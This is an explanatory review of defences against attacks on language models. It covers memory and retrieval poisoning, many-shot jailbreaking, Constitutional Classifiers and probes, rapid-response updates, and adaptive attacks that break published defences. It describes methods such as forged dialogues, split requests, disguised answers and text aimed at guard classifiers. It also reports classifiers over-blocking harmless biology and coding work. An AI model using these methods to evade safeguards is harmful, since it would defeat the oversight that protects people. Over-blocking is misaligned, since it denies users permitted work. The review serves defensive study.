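The guaranteed figures for short answers are much lower than the accuracy under attack because they are based on the worst possible passage for each question. To calculate them, the researchers worked out which keywords an attacker could add or remove and generated an answer for every combination. This requires the clean passages and the correct answer, so an operator can use it to evaluate the defence before deployment but cannot run it on live questions.

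### What isolation costs

A model that reads one example at a time cannot compare examples. On the film site, each prompt would show a positive or a negative review, but not both. Wang and colleagues' results with clean examples suggest how much this can affect accuracy. LLaMA-7B labelled 69% of film reviews correctly with one example and 92% with eight. For Vicuna-7B the difference was only three points, and on DBpedia that model did far better with one example than with eight. Voting might recover some of the lost accuracy, but Xiang and colleagues tested it on retrieved passages, not labelled demonstrations.

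Larger groups let the model compare examples, but they produce fewer votes. The next table applies the 2t rule to the site's ten reviews, assuming every group votes for the same label when the examples are clean.

| Examples per group | Votes | Corrupted examples it can withstand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 |

Pairs of one positive and one negative review look like a reasonable compromise. RobustRAG showed the same trade-off. With Mistral-7B, the version that combines token probabilities lost seven points of clean accuracy on RealtimeQA when it processed each passage separately. Grouping passages in threes eliminated the loss but weakened the guarantee.

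Some questions require information from more than one passage. If one document names a film's director and another gives the director's birthplace, neither document alone is enough to work out where the film's director was born. Xiang and colleagues suggest breaking such questions into simpler ones, but leave this to future work. The extra model calls made RobustRAG between 1.16 and 3.65 times slower than ordinary retrieval. Tan and colleagues cite this slowdown as a reason to compare the texts directly instead.

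### Controlling who can write to the store

Voting depends on a limit to the number of corrupted items, and access control is one way to enforce it. This is easy for the film site because its ten reviews rarely change. Someone can check them once, store a cryptographic signature with them, and have the application reject the set if even one letter has changed. This protects against later tampering, but not against a bad example that passed the initial check.

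An agent's memory is harder to protect because it grows with every conversation. In *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026), the server uses a secret key to calculate a code from each new memory's text, session and time, and attaches the code to the memory. The agent retrieves only memories with a valid code. In 15 invented company scenarios, this reduced the success rate of attacks that wrote entries directly into the database from at least 93% to zero. A keyword list, an entropy test and a check for unusual meaning all failed to stop fluent false statements of company policy.

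Sharma also presents a proof that no filter can guarantee safety by examining only the content of memories. The theorem is too broad as stated, since a filter that rejects everything admits no poisoned memories, but the point is sound for useful filters. A false policy can read exactly like a true one, so the text alone may not show which to trust.

Signatures do not stop an ordinary user whose conversation the server signs and saves. For this attacker, SMSR retrieves m memories, draws k of them at random, generates an answer, and repeats the process several times before taking a majority vote. If t of the m memories are poisoned, the probability that one draw contains none of them is

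C(m − t, k) / C(m, k)

With m = 20 and k = 5, a draw has a 75% chance of omitting a single poisoned memory. Even if every draw that included it produced a bad answer, at least three of five answers would be bad only 10.4% of the time. The measured attack success rate was 8%. The calculated figure rises to about 40% with two poisoned memories and 68% with three, so a persistent user can soon make the guarantee worthless. In another test, where the agent itself saved the poisoned memories after conversations with the attacker, the full defence reduced the success rate from 65% to 5%.

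SMSR also has difficulty counting votes, because poisoned answers tend to have the same wording while correct ones vary. If the system counts exact strings, two identical false answers can beat three correct ones. Sharma therefore uses another model to classify each answer as correct, malicious or neither. An operator whose judge could do this reliably could simply block the malicious answers. In practice the judge would have to recognise which answers agree without knowing which is true, and mistakes in matching them would weaken the guarantee. The agent answered 90% of harmless questions correctly with signatures alone and 85% with both parts of the defence.

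Existing memories can protect an agent in much the same way as clean demonstrations. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, tried to make a medical-records agent confuse one patient with another. The attack succeeded 62% of the time on GPT-4o-mini when the agent's memory was empty. The rate fell to about 6% when the memory already held six legitimate entries, two of them about the targeted patient, but rose to 38% when the agent retrieved ten memories per question instead of three. These figures come from one pair of patients and one final question, so they are weak evidence of rates in a hospital.

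Sunil and colleagues also tested a system that gave each new memory a trust score, based partly on a language model's assessment. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 memories it considered, which kept out the poisoned memories but left the agent with none to use. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 memories with a perfect score, and 54 of them were malicious. A second check at retrieval would not have removed any of these, because it relied on the same scores.

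Attackers can also reach an agent's memory through its tools. An agent may read a malicious web page and save what it learned, and the server would then sign the result as a legitimate memory. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against prompt injection cover memory poisoning only partly. *MemPoison* (2026) recommends stricter rules for what an agent may save, and a check at retrieval that each memory fits the question and other trusted information. According to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026), no earlier study had proposed a defence for the tool route or measured how much one would reduce the agent's usefulness. A signature could still help if it recorded both who saved the information and where it came from, since the agent could then give a memory based on an unknown website less authority than one from the company's own records.

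## Classifiers that check prompts and answers

A separate classifier can read each answer and block the dangerous ones, even after a jailbreak has worked on the model itself. Instructions for making a chemical weapon are easier to judge than many other texts, because they are dangerous however an attacker got a model to write them. Knowing where a text came from matters most when its words don't show whether it is safe.

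A classifier that only labels text as harmful or harmless doesn't continue a forged dialogue as the main model does. If its input is only the answer, adding more demonstrations to the prompt has no effect on it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic's first full account of such a system, lists many-shot jailbreaking and GCG strings among the attacks that a check on answers mitigates. As noted above, Wolf and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this defence. An answer-only check would also suit the forum moderators, because their prompt is full of hateful messages but the model's answers are just labels.

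A classifier that reads the prompt as well as the answer may be more exposed to in-context attacks than one that reads only the answer. The easiest version to build is a general language model instructed to judge conversations, and it learns from examples in its context as other language models do. A forged dialogue shows a model answering requests rather than judging conversations, so it won't necessarily corrupt the classifier's verdict, but an attacker who knows about the classifier could add text aimed at it. Fine-tuning a model specifically for classification probably reduces this risk, though it is still a language model reading the attacker's text.

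Most of the computation also goes into processing the prompt. In 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, Sharma and colleagues counted an average of about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. If a pair of classifiers processes each prompt and answer once, 97% of the tokens it processes are therefore in prompts. A 205-shot attack of nearly 70,000 tokens would require about three and a half times as much processing as the average exchange.

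### Written rules and synthetic examples

Constitutional Classifiers are language models that Anthropic fine-tuned to recognise one dangerous subject. Their training starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English about what to block and allow. The constitution for chemical weapons, for example, blocks help with acquiring or producing restricted chemicals but allows explanations of school chemistry, common medicines and cleaning products.

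A "helpful-only" model, which has not been trained to refuse requests, writes questions in each category and then harmful and harmless answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples, combine them with known jailbreaks, and have a language model generate more attacks, including long ones. The classifiers also train on ordinary questions and answers from contractors to learn what not to flag. The company can cover a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, without collecting real examples.

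One classifier checks the prompt and another checks the answer. The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code, because an answer in code could get past a classifier that checks only the answer.

Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier has to judge unfinished text. After each token t it produces a score z_t, and the function σ turns this into an estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that the whole answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer for good, so what counts in practice is the highest estimate so far. Training on that maximum from the start can be unstable, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. The researchers therefore moved gradually from one target to the other:

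p_t = (1 − ω)·σ(z_t) + ω·max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t))

Here ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. In an automated test on about 10,000 answers to jailbreak prompts, the output classifier stopped 117 of them only after they contained something harmful.

### Human attacks on a strict prototype

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack an early version of the system, which guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and about 183 actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a domain. An answer counted if it earned at least half of a helpful-only model's score on a checklist of relevant details. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90%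 confidence interval of about 3,200 to 7,400.

Participants submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine answered more than six at the half-detail standard, and none answered more than five in full detail. One report looked like a universal jailbreak at first, but a software fault had let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the successful methods, although some participants tried few-shot attacks. In the best reports, participants mostly reworded questions until they looked harmless, or drew out very long answers that earned points on the checklist. This fits the case for checking answers, since plainly harmful text did not get through. The results don't give a success rate for many-shot jailbreaking or show whether anyone tried prompts with hundreds of demonstrations.

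Anthropic concentrates on universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. In the paper's illustrative model, a novice completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. If the guarded system gives full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest, the chance of completing one step is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

The chance of completing a 50-step process is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, with an unguarded model and 0.77⁵⁰, or about 0.0002%, with the guarded one. The size of this gap depends on the assumption that one failure ends the process, but a real attacker might notice a mistake and ask again.

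The prototype was also unusable because it refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic. For a practical version, the team trained smaller classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote a much longer list of harmless topics and reset the thresholds. They then tested it with automated combinations of jailbreaks on ten questions about chemical weapons. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time against Claude's safety training alone and less than 5% with the classifiers. Refusals in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations rose by 0.38 percentage points, and estimated compute use rose by 23.7%.

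The researchers also tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a prompted judge, once with 32 labelled examples in its prompt. Every prompted version blocked fewer attacks, refused more ordinary traffic and cost more than the fine-tuned classifiers.

People spent thousands of hours attacking the strict prototype, while the practical version faced only automated attacks. Some of those drew on the work of Anil and colleagues, but the overall figures combine many-shot prompts with the other attacks.

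### Reading the answer together with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways around the older design. An attacker can scatter pieces of a request through harmless text for the model to reassemble, or can get the model to answer in innocent-sounding substitute words that can be understood only with the prompt. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Under two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer, Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other. This gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce the model's abilities less.

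An exchange classifier replaced the two separate checks. It reads the prompt first, then uses it as context to judge the answer as it is generated. This makes it much easier to recognise what substitute words stand for.

The change could also make the classifier more vulnerable to many-shot jailbreaking, because an exchange classifier processes all the demonstrations before it classifies the answer, while the old output classifier didn't receive them. Its synthetic training data should include long attacks, which may protect it, but the main experiments don't measure whether its classifications change as demonstrations are added. An operator could keep an answer-only check alongside it. Cunningham and colleagues mention that option but tested the exchange classifier by itself.

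### Staged checks and probes

The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run than the older pair, so the researchers put a cheaper one in front of it. The small classifier screens everything and passes about 10% of traffic to a larger one that costs three times as much per exchange. If the larger classifier costs one unit, the average cost is

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units

The first stage accounts for about 77% of that. It can flag more exchanges than necessary because it only sends them for a second check and doesn't refuse them.

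To make the first stage almost free, the team replaced it with a linear probe, a simple formula that reads the main model's internal activations. At token t it computes

z_t = w·a_t + b

where a_t lists the activations from all the model's layers, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The main model has already calculated the activations in order to write its answer. For a model of the size of Gemma 3 27B, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

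Training a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, while the probe has to give a score at every token. A harmful answer and a harmless one may begin with the same innocent sentence. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger an alarm, and then weighted each average z̄_t in the training loss by

u_t = exp(z̄_t) / (sum of exp(z̄_s) over all positions s)

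A harmless opening has a low score and therefore a tiny weight, so the probe can classify it as harmless even if the answer later turns harmful. A high score in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a heavy penalty.

On about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers, the probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%, nearly as low as that of a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The two tended to make different mistakes, and combining their scores worked better than using either alone. In the final system, the probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the Haiku classifier. The system then judges those exchanges by a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the classifier.

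In-context attacks may be able to fool probes, because probes read the same internal state that the demonstrations alter. If the drift that Chen and colleagues observed also lowered the probe's score, the exchange would never reach the second classifier. However, the probe also scores the answer as the model writes it, and the harm may be easier to detect there. The comparison of probes and classifiers cannot show whether probes detect these attacks reliably, because the researchers limited its exchanges to 20,000 tokens. That limit allows about 59 demonstrations of the length that Anil and colleagues used, far fewer than the 205 in their most successful attacks on Claude 2.0.

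The next table compares the four systems. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that extracted at least half the detail on more than five of eight target questions. The cost column is relative to running the older pair of classifiers, not to running Claude.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100% | 0.073% |
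| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 28% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final version clearly uses less compute than the older pair of classifiers. It adds about 1% to the compute needed to run the model, whereas the older pair added about 25% if its overhead matched that of the 2025 system.

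The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. At the older pair's rate, attackers would have found between three and four high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. Even if the new system were no better, they would find one or none about 12% of the time. The four systems also guarded different Claude models, and the organisers changed the rewards and questions.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Participants in the bounty programme also failed to find one for the third system in the table, but experts working outside the programme succeeded with considerable effort and automated tools.

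Cunningham and colleagues' final system refused 0.05% of traffic, compared with 0.073% for the older design in their own comparison. This improvement is smaller than their contrast with the 2025 system's 0.38% suggests.

### Deployment in 2026

By mid-2026, classifiers were a central safeguard on Anthropic's strongest public model, Claude Fable 5. SC Media reported that the company had trained the cybersecurity classifiers on harmful exchanges and on attacks from automated red-teamers. When a classifier is triggered, a less capable Claude model handles the request. According to SecurityWeek, at least 95% of early sessions never used this fallback, and an external bounty programme of more than 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak.

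According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5's classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless, and the company made this margin much larger than at any earlier launch. A narrow jailbreak may therefore unlock only requests within that margin. The margin also blocks useful work. Zvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of biology questions that triggered the fallback "sometimes comically" broad. When Anthropic retrained a classifier to stop one reported bypass, false alarms in routine coding rose.

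Anthropic concedes that full robustness to jailbreaks is probably impossible, and uses classifiers alongside safety training and later analysis of misuse. It doesn't give a success rate for many-shot jailbreaking in that account or in its more detailed description of the cybersecurity classifiers. Bounty hunters failed to find a universal jailbreak, which is indirect evidence that many-shot jailbreaking doesn't work well against Fable 5, but this doesn't show how well the attack works at a particular prompt length.

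In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic separately delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

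Amodei's statement shows that classifiers must meet a higher standard as models become more capable. A miss rate that is acceptable for a model that explains textbook chemistry may be far too high for one that can find unknown flaws in widely used software. Amodei named no particular attack, so the statement is not evidence that many-shot prompts defeat the classifiers.

### Harms outside a classifier's view

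A classifier screens only for the subjects its rules cover. Anthropic's chemical-weapons constitution lists phishing scams, fake IDs and insider trading among the things the classifier should let through, because they have nothing to do with chemical weapons. Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers leave out fraud that involves no malware, though Anthropic says separate classifiers cover some of the excluded topics. A weapons classifier would let through most of what Anil and colleagues got Claude 2.0 to produce, such as insults and discriminatory text.

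Classifiers that cover only some subjects can also help an attacker whose final request is on a covered subject. The attacker can take the demonstrations from a mixture of other subjects, which still had some effect on Claude 2.0. An input classifier ignores these demonstrations, so only the final question and its answer can be caught.

Classifiers also protect a model only if the provider runs them. As with input sanitisation, anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the external check or delete the probe.

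Some harm doesn't appear in any single answer. Participants in Anthropic's first bounty programme split dangerous tasks into innocent-looking questions, and it may be right to allow each answer even if the attacker later combines them. In cybersecurity, a criminal and a company testing its own defences can use the same exploit. Anthropic says the difference is who is doing the work and under what authorisation, and a classifier usually cannot determine either from the text. Anthropic therefore expects to block such requests on Fable 5 until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.

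## What research has to follow the discovery of a new attack

A rushed fix can cause new false alarms, as one did in Fable 5's classifiers. It can also fail to stop the attack, either because it blocks only the exact wording that was reported or because it targets a part of the prompt that didn't make the attack work. Researchers therefore need to find out why an attack works before they build a defence, and then try to break the defence themselves.

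### Finding the cause

Many-shot jailbreaking may work because the model imitates the hundreds of harmful answers in the prompt, or because those answers make the prompt very long. To separate the two effects, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, filled the context with different kinds of text before asking a harmful question. Some prompts contained harmful questions and answers, while others contained harmless ones, ordinary essays or meaningless filler. The longest were about 128,000 tokens.

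The researchers ran the main experiments on six models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, from Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. They used 50 harmful questions, leaving out any that the models would answer when asked directly. GPT-4o judged the answers. The table shows attack success rates on Llama 3.1 70B, by the approximate length of the text before the question.

| Text before the question | 2,000 tokens | 8,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 |
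|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful questions and answers | 4% | 2% | 4% | 84.8% |
| Harmless questions and answers | 89.5% | 44.5% | 0% | 33.1% |
| Filler arranged as questions and answers | 60.5% | 47% | 0% | 76% |
| Filler as continuous prose | 47.3% | 56% | 29.3% | 95.3% |
| Essays | 20.7% | 91.3% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Every prompt used to produce these figures also began with an instruction telling the model that its safety rules no longer applied. This instruction alone succeeded only about 3% of the time, but adding a single harmless question and answer raised the rate to 83%. Harmless text can therefore make a malicious instruction much more effective, though these results don't show whether it weakens refusals by itself.

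Kim and colleagues tested harmful demonstrations with an ordinary instruction to be a helpful assistant. At about 64,000 tokens, the attack succeeded 10% of the time on Qwen2.5-7B, 4% on Llama 3.1 70B and less than 1% on the other four models. At 128,000 tokens, the rate rose to 92% on Qwen2.5-7B and 78% on Llama 3.1 70B. It was 22% on Qwen2.5-14B, 4% on Qwen2.5-72B and zero on the two smaller Llama models.

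Harmful examples alone don't easily explain these results. In the simple Bayesian account, a harmless example should make no difference, because a complying assistant and a refusing one would both answer a harmless question. Any forged reply after the malicious instruction may have an effect because it shows an assistant that has gone along with the instruction, but that wouldn't explain the effect of essays or continuous filler, which contain no replies.

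Safety training may have made Llama 3.1 more resistant to harmful demonstrations but more vulnerable to harmless ones. Meta had fine-tuned the model to resist many-shot jailbreaking, which could be why a few thousand tokens of harmful demonstrations did so little. Kim and colleagues found that the 8B version from before instruction tuning was more vulnerable to harmful examples and resisted harmless ones, while the tuned version showed the opposite pattern. A developer who tested only with harmful demonstrations would have seen an improvement and missed the new problem.

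### Length, number and content

The paper concludes that context length matters most. The best evidence comes from tests with demonstrations of different sizes. When the context was full, 128 long demonstrations succeeded 88% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B, 512 medium ones 85% and 2,048 short ones 80%, so a sixteenfold change in number made little difference. With 128 demonstrations of each size, the rate was 88% for long ones, 4% for medium ones and 68% for short ones.

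But length doesn't have a consistent effect either. In four of the table's five rows, the success rate falls and then rises again as the text gets longer. At 128,000 tokens, it ranges from 15% to 95% depending on the content. Topic also mattered, but the researchers found no consistent pattern across models. On Llama 3.1 70B with a full context, demonstrations about discrimination succeeded 43% of the time, while those about crime succeeded 100% of the time.

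Some of the failures near the limit of the context window may not be useful to an attacker. The judge's instructions focused on whether the model had accepted or refused the request, so the judge could have counted a garbled answer as a successful attack. Kim and colleagues report 96% accuracy for the judge, but they measured it on a sample of questions and answers from public datasets, not on answers to 128,000-token prompts. They did not test whether the models could still do ordinary tasks at that length.

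Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, measured how padding a prompt affects both refusal of harmful tasks and completion of harmless ones. They gave four models tasks that required tools such as a search engine, and added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. As random padding grew, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to 40%. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to 10% according to the paper's abstract, or to about 40% according to its results section. Grok 4 Fast also stopped completing harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens, so its lower refusal rate did not make it more useful to an attacker.

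*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models still refused explicit harmful requests in long contexts. Refusals fell sharply when a model had to piece the harmful goal together from fragments, and often fell further as the context grew. The models could accurately reconstruct harmless goals from fragments, so misunderstanding the text probably did not cause the failures.

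Together, these studies suggest that long contexts can weaken refusals, but that the effect depends on the model, the surrounding text and how openly the prompt states the request. Defences therefore also have to cover long prompts that contain no harmful demonstrations. A filter that looks for harmful demonstrations will miss a prompt padded with essays, and fine-tuning on harmful demonstrations may not protect against one either. A classifier that checks only the model's answer should be less affected.

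### Building a defence from one example

When people are already using an attack, a company can't wait to understand it fully before responding. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) measures how much protection a defender can get from a few observed cases. It assumes that the company can recognise a harmful answer after sending it, for example through a slower review, and then use the prompt that produced it to block similar prompts.

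The method depends on attack proliferation, in which a language model receives one successful jailbreak, summarises its strategy, and writes a new prompt that applies the strategy to a different harmful request. The researchers made 1,000 attempts for each type of attack. Some failed because the new prompt no longer followed the original strategy or did not ask for the intended information.

The defender can use the resulting collection in several ways. In the most successful version, the researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2, a classifier that reads each prompt before the main model does, on 5,000 to 6,000 attack prompts and an equal number of harmless ones. They then adjusted its threshold to keep the refusal rate on training data unchanged. In other versions, they wrote text-matching rules, added a warning to the prompt, or gave the classifier the five most similar attacks as examples in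 its context.

The tests covered six types of attack, including many-shot jailbreaking, and three main models: GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. For each type, the researchers held out new prompts of the observed kind and a variant that the defence had not seen, such as one with a different code or fictional setting.

Given one example of each attack type, the fine-tuned classifier reduced the average success rate by 99.6% for the observed types and by 93.6% for unseen variants. If an attack had worked half the time, these reductions would lower its success rate to 0.2% and 3.2%, respectively. Text-matching rules also worked well on the observed types but much less well on variants, because an attacker can change the wording the rules look for.

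Proliferation accounted for much of the improvement. With 1,000 attempts per type of attack, it reduced the average success rate against the fine-tuned classifier from 12% to about 1.3% across both sets of attacks. Using a more capable model to write the variants reduced the success rate by up to about 40%, though the improvement with capability was uneven.

The many-shot part of the test is less demanding than the averages suggest. Its unseen variant only added more demonstrations, and the guard processes at most 8,192 tokens. It cuts the middle out of longer prompts, so extra demonstrations beyond that length don't change how much of the attack it processes. The researchers also excluded GPT-4o from this part because the many-shot attack never worked on it. Kim and colleagues' results suggest harder variants, such as one that replaces some of the harmful demonstrations with harmless text.

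Peng and colleagues could not get an ordinary many-shot prompt past the original guard. To create an attack worth defending against, they had to add text meant to influence the guard's verdict, which worked. This shows that even a classifier fine-tuned as a guard can follow instructions in the text it is judging.

Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, but the test was an easy one. It used real ChatGPT queries from WildChat, a collection whose creators had filtered out inappropriate content. The guard was also trained on queries from the same collection, which the researchers acknowledge may partly explain the result. This test can't show how the guard would treat a long, harmless prompt that looks like an attack.

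### Teaching a classifier what to allow

The Chinese security company Sangfor has tried a similar approach on live traffic. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which has updated a classifier at the company since April 2026. When staff confirm a new kind of attack, they write a description and collect at least 30 examples. Language models turn these into rules for rewriting text in the style of the attack, and apply the rules to both harmful and harmless requests. Each update uses about 4,000 examples, half of them harmless.

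The harmless half teaches the classifier that an unusual style isn't dangerous in itself. Between 20% and 30% of these examples are also deliberately close to the boundary. For many-shot jailbreaking, the same principle would mean adding long runs of harmless questions and answers, and prompts such as the forum moderators' collection of labelled hateful messages.

An update took 16 to 24 hours and about two hours of staff time, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the earlier manual process. In two months, the system closed 14 of 15 new threats without further human intervention. Ming and colleagues counted a threat as closed when the updated classifier met the company's own standard for release, so the figure doesn't show how long each repair would withstand a determined attacker. None of the six threats they describe in detail was a many-shot attack.

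Repeated updates can also make a classifier forget earlier attacks, so a company should repeat its old tests after each one. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) tested a classifier that learned from successive waves of new attacks. The classifier reached its best rate of blocking them after a median of two update steps, compared with four for LlamaGuard, and retained more of its earlier knowledge than the fixed designs did.

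### Retrieving refusals that match the attack

A developer can also respond to a new attack without training anything. *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a store of safety demonstrations, each pairing a harmful request with a refusal. When someone reports a new attack, the developer applies it to a set of harmful requests, pairs each one with a refusal, and adds the pairs to the store. For every later query, a search model retrieves the most similar demonstrations and places them before the user's text.

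In a preliminary test with three attacks, four demonstrations matching the attack were enough to bring the average success rate below 10%. The researchers then tested whether the search would find matching demonstrations in stores of 500 to 50,000. For two of the attacks, almost all the retrieved demonstrations matched once the store held 8 to 16 for that attack. Retrieval was less accurate for the third attack, which translated requests into another language, because the store already contained other multilingual prompts.

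For the full system, the researchers added 100 demonstrations for each of the three attacks in the first three rows of the table. The last row shows the result for a prompt with 50 harmful demonstrations. To defend against this prompt, the system had only demonstrations of refusing plain requests. All figures are average success rates on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral 7B.

| Attack | No defence | In-Context Defense | Safety Context Retrieval |
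|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 13.3% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Skeleton Key | 53.4% | 40.8% | 20.4% |
| ReNeLLM | 58.3% | 20.3% | 9.7% |
| 50 harmful demonstrations | 45.4% | 20.3% | 7.4% |

Skeleton Key prompts the model to attach a warning to a harmful answer instead of refusing, and ReNeLLM hides the request in a task such as completing code. The full system's 20.4% on Skeleton Key is worse than expected from the preliminary result, although retrieval for that attack was nearly perfect. On Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate fell only from 42.9% to 32.6%. Retrieving the right examples therefore does not always make the model follow them.

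The result on harmful demonstrations is encouraging, but 50 demonstrations are few for a many-shot attack. The system places its example refusals before the attacker's text, a position that worked poorly against long attacks in the studies of In-Context Defense and SafeEnd. Its prompt also contains an instruction to answer safely, so the examples may not account for the whole result.

Scores on tests of general knowledge and mathematics changed little. Answering a set of knowledge questions took 81 seconds instead of 49, and the search model needed an extra 29 gigabytes of memory, so the overhead is larger than the paper implies by calling it negligible. Chen, Wei and colleagues did not test over-refusal, which is a serious omission because the system retrieves refusals for every query, and a harmless request that resembles a known attack will retrieve refusals of very similar requests.

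They prefer retrieval to the rapid-response method because repeated fine-tuning is expensive and can damage a model's other skills. But Peng and colleagues fine-tuned a separate classifier and left the main model unchanged, which weakens the objection. Retrieval is still simpler to update, but the tests used new prompts from the same attacks as the stored examples, so they do not show how well retrieval would block a variant of those attacks.

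### Why old attacks cannot prove a defence

Both kinds of repair start from known attacks. Testing a repair on more prompts from the same source shows only whether it can recognise prompts from that source, but an attacker has no reason to keep using prompts that the defence blocks.

Even a low success rate gives limited protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

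1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt is independent and has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an over 99% chance in 500. Real attackers may do better, because they can learn from failed attempts what to change. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes an imbalance in which attackers learn about a fixed defence that learns nothing about them, and argues that defences should update themselves from the attacks they encounter.

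*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested new attacks on 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates close to zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

Existing types of attack were enough. For each defence, the researchers chose whichever method seemed most suitable from search programs, gradients and reinforcement learning, and used it to propose prompts, score the results and improve the next attempt. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Because a search program can learn to exploit an automated judge's mistakes, they checked the successful attacks by hand.

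Several of the broken defences resemble those proposed against in-context attacks. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's trusted instruction after untrusted text, so the model reads it last. A standard set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against this and a related defence, but an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Putting trusted text at the end is therefore not enough to stop an attacker who can plan for it. The test concerned prompt injection, though, so it doesn't show that SafeEnd would fail in the same way.

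Training on a fixed collection of attacks also gave little protection. One fine-tuned model had a reported attack success rate of 2%, which rose to 96% under adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues note that adversarial training made image classifiers meaningfully robust only when researchers generated new attacks against the model as it learned. Ackerman and Panickssery also trained on a fixed collection, so their flat slopes need to be tested under adaptive attack.

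Three of the four filters failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth failed 71% of the time. The attacker could see each filter's confidence score, which a company would normally hide, and most of the filters were small classifiers. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often an attacker would get past Anthropic's much larger classifiers, but they show that a filter's score on known attacks does not reliably indicate its strength.

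The study assumes an attacker with plenty of computing power because it tests whether a defence can be broken, not how much effort that takes. The effort also matters to a company, because a defence that forces an attacker to make thousands of attempts gives the company time to notice and close the account. Researchers can measure this benefit by reporting the attack's success rate after 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts instead of a single rate.

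Human testers remain necessary because a defence can withstand automated attacks and still fail against people. On a selected set of defences, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people were competing with one program.

The same problem affects a model's built-in training. Polyakov and Kuznetsov (2026) found in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* that GPT-5.4 resisted plain harmful demonstrations but did not always resist the same content presented differently.

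### What to disclose, to whom and when

The company that runs the affected model needs the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and the success rates as soon as the discoverer has confirmed that the attack works. The company may not need many prompts. Peng and colleagues built their defence from one example of each attack, and Sangfor's process starts with 30 examples and a description. A private report can therefore be enough to start a repair without revealing the attack to anyone else.

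Other developers should hear about the attack soon afterwards, also in private. Kim and colleagues found related weaknesses in models from two companies, so reporting to only one would have left the other's users exposed. Anthropic set a useful precedent when it briefed competitors before announcing many-shot jailbreaking.

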